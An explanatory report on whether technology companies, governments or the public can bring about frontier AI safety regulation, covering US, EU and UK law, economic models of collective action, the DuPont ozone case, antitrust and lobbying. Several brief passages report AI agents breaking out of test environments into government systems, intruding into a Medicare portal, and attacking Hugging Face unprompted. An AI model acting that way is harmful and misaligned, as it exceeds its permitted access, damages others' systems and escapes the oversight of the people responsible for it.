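# Who could bring about government action on frontier AI safety: technology companies, governments or the public

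## What government action on frontier AI involves and who can press for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both from 2026. Unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can write code, draft a contract and search a network for security flaws. The handful of companies that train frontier models, most of them in the United States and China, are usually called frontier developers. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition tend to base it on the amount of computing used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some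 bills add a revenue test. HB 286, a Utah proposal that failed in 2026, had the same computing threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The first argument for government action is that developers judge the safety of their own products. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard evidence in 2026 that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Harm can also come before a model goes on sale. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), mentions AI agents (models that take actions through software as well as answering questions) that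 broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though its staff remained "highly uncertain", according to a passage published by the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives who favours safety rules, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the argument he hears against them is competition with China. President Trump's administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

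People who want governments to act on frontier AI disagree about where the pressure will come from. Some expect it from companies, some from governments themselves, some from the public, and some from experts and accidents that may influence all three. The answer depends largely on which action they have in mind, because the measures under discussion range from signed commitments to outright bans.

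### The kinds of action, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary commitments are safety promises that no law enforces. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises about internal controls and outside audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that these promises can still shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed.

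A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information or give it to officials. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they train on, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Incident reporting is more demanding, because developers have to reveal their failures promptly. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the UK government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that success would depend on which organisations the rule covers, what counts as "frontier" and how officials define an incident. She added that a reporting rule also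 requires monitoring, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, took months to come to light.

In an independent audit, an outside body with access to a developer's records and systems checks the developer's safety claims. According to Saxena, the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to submit to review by "independent verification organizations".

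A developer could comply with all of these and still release a dangerous model, unless a government can block the release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The US government has blocked models without any law on frontier safety. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, and the company had to switch them off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A government can therefore have the power to block models before it has published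 any test for when to use that power.

Bans rule out a kind of system or use altogether. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), an EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But a general-purpose image tool that could produce such pictures stays legal if it has adequate safeguards against doing so, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A ban on training models above some level of capability would be a much larger step.

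### Four stages of policy-making

Driving government action involves four different jobs: drawing attention to the problem, drafting a rule, getting it adopted and enforcing it.

Officials, journalists and voters can follow only a few problems at a time. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm or near miss, can make a problem a higher priority for them. By October 2026, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models had put pressure on governments to regulate, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But a worried public rarely has a view on what the rule should be.

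Drafting turns concern about frontier AI into definitions, thresholds and deadlines, and a single clause can have large effects. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This is an example of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Few voters will read Section 9(b), but companies, campaign groups and academics with lawyers and technical staff will, which gives them an advantage at this stage that they may not have at the others.

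A bill usually needs to pass several votes and be signed, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Enforcement comes last, often after the public has lost interest. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), offered a precedent: Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it created an inspectorate, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

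Different actors may matter at different stages. Public alarm can put AI on the agenda while companies supply most of the wording, and a company that helped pass a rule may resist its enforcement. The stages also have no fixed order, because a change in who will make the decision can reopen the drafting. Sixteen days after the elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, published an outline that rewrote Section 9(b).

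### Who finds it easy to organise

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. To see why, suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in all, and would be worth $8 to each of 250 million adults, or $2 billion in all. The public would then have twice as much at stake as the companies. Suppose also that a $20 million campaign for or against the rule would shift its chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

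For one company, a 20-point better chance of avoiding a $200 million cost is worth $40 million, so it would gain by paying for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing. For the public, the same shift in the other direction is worth $400 million, twenty times the price of the campaign, and 8 cents from every adult would cover it. But the shift is worth only $1.60 to each adult, who gets the same protection whether or not they pay. Each is therefore tempted to let others pay, which economists call free riding. If enough people do so, only the campaign against the rule will have money.

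Olson allowed for exceptions. A large group can organise if it gives members something that outsiders cannot have, as a motoring club does with breakdown cover, or if a few members care enough to pay for everybody. A wealthy donor who funds a safety group fits the second case. The $8 figure is also open to question, because someone who fears a catastrophe would put it far higher, though she could still leave the work to others. The theory predicts who will organise but not what they will ask for, so the five companies could also pay for a campaign for a rule that suited them.

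In US elections, small groups with money can use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Large groups have votes, but whether those votes affect AI policy depends on the issue's salience, which is how much it influences the way people vote or act. A voter who tells a pollster that she wants strict testing of AI models may still choose her candidate based on the price of petrol. When salience is high, a large group may not need much organisation, because politicians can see for themselves that they could lose votes.

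### Who pays and who gains

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and the benefits each to fall on a few or to spread over many. He argued that each combination produces its own kind of politics.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | *Interest-group politics*: two organised sides fight and bargain, as employers and unions do over labour law | *Entrepreneurial politics*: those who would pay resist, and the rule passes only if someone rouses the public, as with car safety in the 1960s |
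| **Costs spread over many** | *Client politics*: those who gain lobby quietly and those who pay hardly notice, as with many farm subsidies | *Majoritarian politics*: neither side has a special reason to organise, and broad opinion counts for most, as with state pensions |

Frontier AI rules seem at first to be a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would bear the costs of audits and delayed releases while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster. On this reading, getting the rules adopted requires a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time and reputation in promoting a policy, and a scandal or accident would help.

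That placement is open to dispute. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow may protect them from smaller rivals. If so, a few companies gain while the public faces higher prices and less choice. That would be client politics, where people most often suspect regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because the company and the public may want the same thing. A critic has to show that the rule left the public worse off.

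One argument from industry groups points towards majoritarian politics. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. If it were even roughly right, the costs of state rules would reach far beyond developers. There is also a case for interest-group politics, because audit requirements would create business for auditors. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees AI assurance, which means testing and checking AI systems, as a possible British export industry.

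Who can press for government action on frontier AI probably depends on the measure. A power to block releases puts its costs on a few companies and fits the entrepreneurial cell well, while preemption benefits those same companies. A bill that contains both, as the FRONTIER Act may, belongs in two cells, so it is hard to predict who will support it.

### The law in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith noted on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The companies behind the September accord have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors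 by the end of the year, and they want the accord's independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. Over the past year the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is still pending in the House. Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn its Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.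 Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" to assess risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring,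 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028.

The United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute can test models only with the developers' cooperation. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, and called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He did not announce a frontier AI bill. The Commons committee has recommended one for the next parliamentary session, along with a regulator that could pause training and prohibit deployment.

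## The case that technology companies will lead

People who expect companies to bring about government action begin with what the companies know. A developer can study a model during training, months before anyone outside uses it, and is often the first to learn that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, publish risk reports that include some of what they find. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, but says these reports often reveal things that are very alarming or embarrassing for the companies. Officials would have few other ways to learn this information.

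Companies also work faster than legislatures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. On this view, a government that waits until it understands the technology for itself will always regulate the previous generation of models.

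Technology companies also have the advantage of being able to draft legislation themselves. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a discussion draft of a frontier safety bill, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Although the Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, it approves of this kind of definition in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, because a clear numerical threshold gives officials less room to use their powers arbitrarily. It also points out that the president could veto any bill from the new Congress. A bill that the leading developers already accept probably has a better chance of surviving a veto than one they oppose.

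Amodei gives a two-part answer to why a company would want to be regulated. The first part is what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in recruitment. When someone chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But a company that can hire without it has no reason to change, and Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The second part of his answer is that a careful company needs the government to make its competitors careful too.

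### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

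He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stood in the way.
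3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Laws take time, Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so companies should set standards voluntarily, without waiting for Congress, while work on regulation continues. He was not asking for a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He considered current models worth studying, and believed that an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the risk.

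Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of Dario Amodei's proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back public releases would fall well short of what Amodei wanted, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that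 OpenAI had not released.

The political response was less friendly. Within 72 hours of the essay's publication, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The White House accord he signed later that month was voluntary, so the companies' access to him had not been enough to get them a law.

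Amodei's second essay, in November, was more specific about legislation. He wanted developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or sell it. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative website, government agencies or testers they license would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block training or release. The other principles were embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a wider policy of pacing. Amodei also opposed broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause.

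If Congress enacted all this, the US government would have more control over frontier developers than any current American law gives it. Anthropic risks little by asking for it while no such bill is close to passing, so the company's actions in the meantime are better evidence of its intentions. Amodei says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). Its record on outside evaluators is more mixed. According to thezvi, both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

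### Why a company might want a rule that binds its rivals

A simple game shows how a company can sincerely want a rule and still refuse to slow down without one. Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth $120 billion a year. If they develop AI at the same speed, they split the market equally. If only one goes fast, it takes $90 billion and the other takes $30 billion. Speed also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry, so suppose each company that goes fast reduces both companies' expected earnings by $10 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

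| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| **A goes fast** | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each go fast or slow. If B goes slow, A earns $80 billion by going fast and $60 billion by going slow. If B goes fast, A earns $40 billion by going fast and $20 billion by going slow. Either way, A earns $20 billion more by going fast, and the same is true of B. Both therefore go fast and earn $40 billion each, although they would earn $60 billion each if both went slow. A promise to slow down would not hold, because each company would gain $20 billion by breaking it. But both would support a law that fined companies more than $20 billion for going fast, because both would then go slow and earn $60 billion each.

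Now add a third company, C, which the law does not reach and which always goes fast. With no law, all three go fast, share the market equally and lose $30 billion each to the risk of accidents, which leaves them $10 billion each. If a law slows only A and B, what they earn depends on how much of the market C takes:

- If C takes half, A and B earn $20 billion each after the $10 billion loss from C's speed. The law still helps them, but the gain has fallen from $20 billion to $10 billion.
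- If C takes two-thirds, A and B earn $10 billion each, exactly what they would have earned without the law.
- If C takes three-quarters, as a lone fast company did in the first game, A and B earn $5 billion each and would rather have no law.

A law that covered all three would give each $40 billion. A and B therefore have good reason to press for wide coverage, and to lose interest if a strong competitor is likely to escape the law. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei arguing for regulating all US frontier companies because regulation also covers those unwilling to cooperate. An American law would still not cover Chinese developers, so he pairs regulation with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

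A more detailed race model suggests that restricting chips may not get a lagging competitor to join a pause. The New Indian Express describes the model, which comes from a preprint by KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. It has two competitors and varies the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty over whether there is a prize. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect.

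In the simple game, a company would slow down without any law if going fast cost it more than $30 billion in expected losses from its own contribution to the accident risk. Critics therefore ask why companies that talk about catastrophe keep racing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei's position is consistent if he believes that others would build the dangerous systems anyway, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk is then small. That belief also suits Anthropic's interests, since the company has much to gain from staying in the race.

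Any such law would also need a way to detect violations. Satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill could report that it was going too fast but could not make it stop.

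### DuPont and the ozone layer

Companies have helped bring in strict rules on their own products before. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable research showed a danger to health. It then spent about a decade opposing further regulation, and in 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to do the same.

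DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont told three US senators in a letter that it still saw no need for a complete phase-out. On 15 March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

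Profit explains part of this. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had the chemists to develop replacements it could sell for several times the price. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, makes this argument. But DuPont had no replacement ready to sell. It had identified promising compounds in the 1970s, including the refrigerant HFC-134a, then cut back the research in the early 1980s when the threat of regulation faded. In 1986 it said replacements would take about five more years. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the popular story that DuPont changed sides because it already had substitutes.

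Fear of a one-sided rule also mattered. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while many European countries had not, and by 1986 a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the US government towards new domestic limits. DuPont could expect restrictions at home that its European competitors would escape. An international agreement would bind them all, and A and B want C covered by the law for the same reason.

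DuPont's history therefore supports a modest version of the case that companies will lead. The company's support made the ozone treaty easier to agree and probably easier to carry out, but it came twelve years after the first warning, when regulation already looked likely. Profit made the change affordable but doesn't explain its timing, since DuPont decided to stop production so soon after the new scientific findings. Frontier AI developers are also less able to change than DuPont was. AI models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither has a safer product that it could sell at a higher price if the law restricted its current one.

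### Would safety rules keep competitors out?

The most common objection is that companies ask for rules to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, raised it three days after Amodei's essay. He stressed that he was giving his personal opinion and said that such companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), though he did not name Anthropic. A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). If he is right about costs, the leading companies can expect more new competitors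 and have more to gain from a rule that makes entry expensive.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

A safety law could create a barrier for small developers if complying costs the same whatever a developer's size. Suppose that every developer must spend $50 million a year on auditors, security staff and lawyers, and that profit before this cost is 20% of revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.5% of its $10 billion profit, while a company with revenue of $500 million would lose half of its $100 million profit. Investors would have good reason to avoid the small company, even if its models were just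 as safe.

Supporters of safety rules reply that the law can exempt small companies. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare younger companies that are not at the frontier. A company just below the $500 million revenue threshold in Utah's HB 286, for example, would have avoided most of the cost. Exemptions are a good answer to the objection for the great majority of AI businesses, which never train a frontier model.

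It works less well for a company that is growing. With the same $50 million cost and 20% profit, a company just under the $500 million threshold makes a profit of about $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold and has to pay the $50 million, it needs $750 million in revenue to make the same profit. Growing by half would bring it no extra profit, so it might prefer to stay under the threshold or sell itself to a larger competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

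Choosing the threshold is a harder problem. A test based only on computing power, like the FRONTIER Act's, gives no relief to a young company that trains a very large model, the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders. A revenue test would exempt that company, but it would also let a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales train a dangerous model outside the rules, as company C does in the game. Lawmakers therefore cannot fully protect new competitors at the frontier while also covering every dangerous model. An exemption from paperwork also would not help a company under a speed limit, because a company that is behind can overtake the leader only by improving faster.

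Different rules in different states can add to the burden. At the panel Keith covered in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said inconsistent requirements are hardest on smaller businesses. He wants a single national standard, which would also suit CCIA's large members.

Another worry is who would do the checking. The American Conservative says that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. Whether or not this complaint has merit, similar ones would keep arising under a law that let developers choose their own evaluators.

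The objection is more about whether the rules would be good than whether companies can bring them about, since a company that expects to profit from a law will push harder for it. Some of what Amodei wants also fits badly with a plan to shut out competitors. A company seeking protection would normally prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws and limits its liability, and he opposes both provisions. But large companies can cope with lawsuits and multiple state laws more easily than small ones.

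### The antitrust question

Amodei's plan drew most suspicion for proposing that competitors agree to slow down, because US antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson said that a request for regulation together with an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

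Companies that agree to slow AI development risk breaking antitrust law, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement solely to slow development could count as a limit on output, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

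Companies can still cooperate a good deal without a waiver. US antitrust authorities have said that competitors may share information about cybersecurity threats. Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for those talks. His view and Amodei's are compatible if they mean different kinds of talks. Companies that share test results or jointly fund safety research, while each sets its own timetable, run fairly little legal risk. A joint promise not to train models above a certain size before a certain date is much riskier.

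A law would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same speed limit have not made an agreement with one another. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from campaigning jointly for legislation, even legislation that would harm their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore jointly ask Congress for a limit that would be legally risky to agree on among themselves.

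## What companies have done with their political influence

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a company record on US federal lobbying from July to September 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

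Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent $5.64 million, OpenAI $3.75 million and Nvidia $6.04 million.

The older technology companies spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one report, Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the latest quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

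### What the totals leave out

Companies almost certainly spent most of this money on issues other than AI safety. Apple lobbied on tariffs, semiconductor manufacturing and bills that would make app stores check users' ages. Nvidia's subjects included 6G networks and quantum computing. Even Anthropic's list ranges from children's online safety to chip exports and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI's list is more closely related to AI safety, with security tests of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, but it also includes copyright. Companies report one total for the quarter and a list of subjects, so outsiders can't work out how much they spent on each.

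The filings also don't show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points this out and adds that a declared expense is no evidence that the lobbying worked. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. He may be right about most of the money, but lobbying totals cannot prove it. Some of the lobbying is for government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for a supportive industrial policy as much as against regulation.

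Comparisons between companies are also rough. Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, although their own filings add up to $5.79 million.

Companies can also spend money on politics outside federal lobbying. In November 2025 Build American AI, an industry-funded group, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal AI rule that would override state laws, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

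### How companies influence policy

Much of a company's influence never passes through a lobbyist. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a serving and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of them worked at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the six that came up most often:

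| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels for officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, which may also need a company's computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
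| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only ones who understand it |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |

Companies set the agenda partly by choosing what the argument is about. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. A company can also introduce its own standard before the government sets one. One think-tank executive said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that such policies can also do good.

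Trade associations add to the influence of their members. The serving staffer said these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and another interviewee said governments defer to what looks like an industry consensus. A company can therefore praise regulation in public while an association it helps fund opposes a bill.

Most interviewees who worried about capture feared it would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, the danger that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, stressed in 2026. One of the three, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. The legal scholar Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues the opposite, that new laws for particular technologies tend to entrench the largest companies. Both fears begin with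 well-organised companies shaping the text of a rule, whether to get too little regulation or too much.

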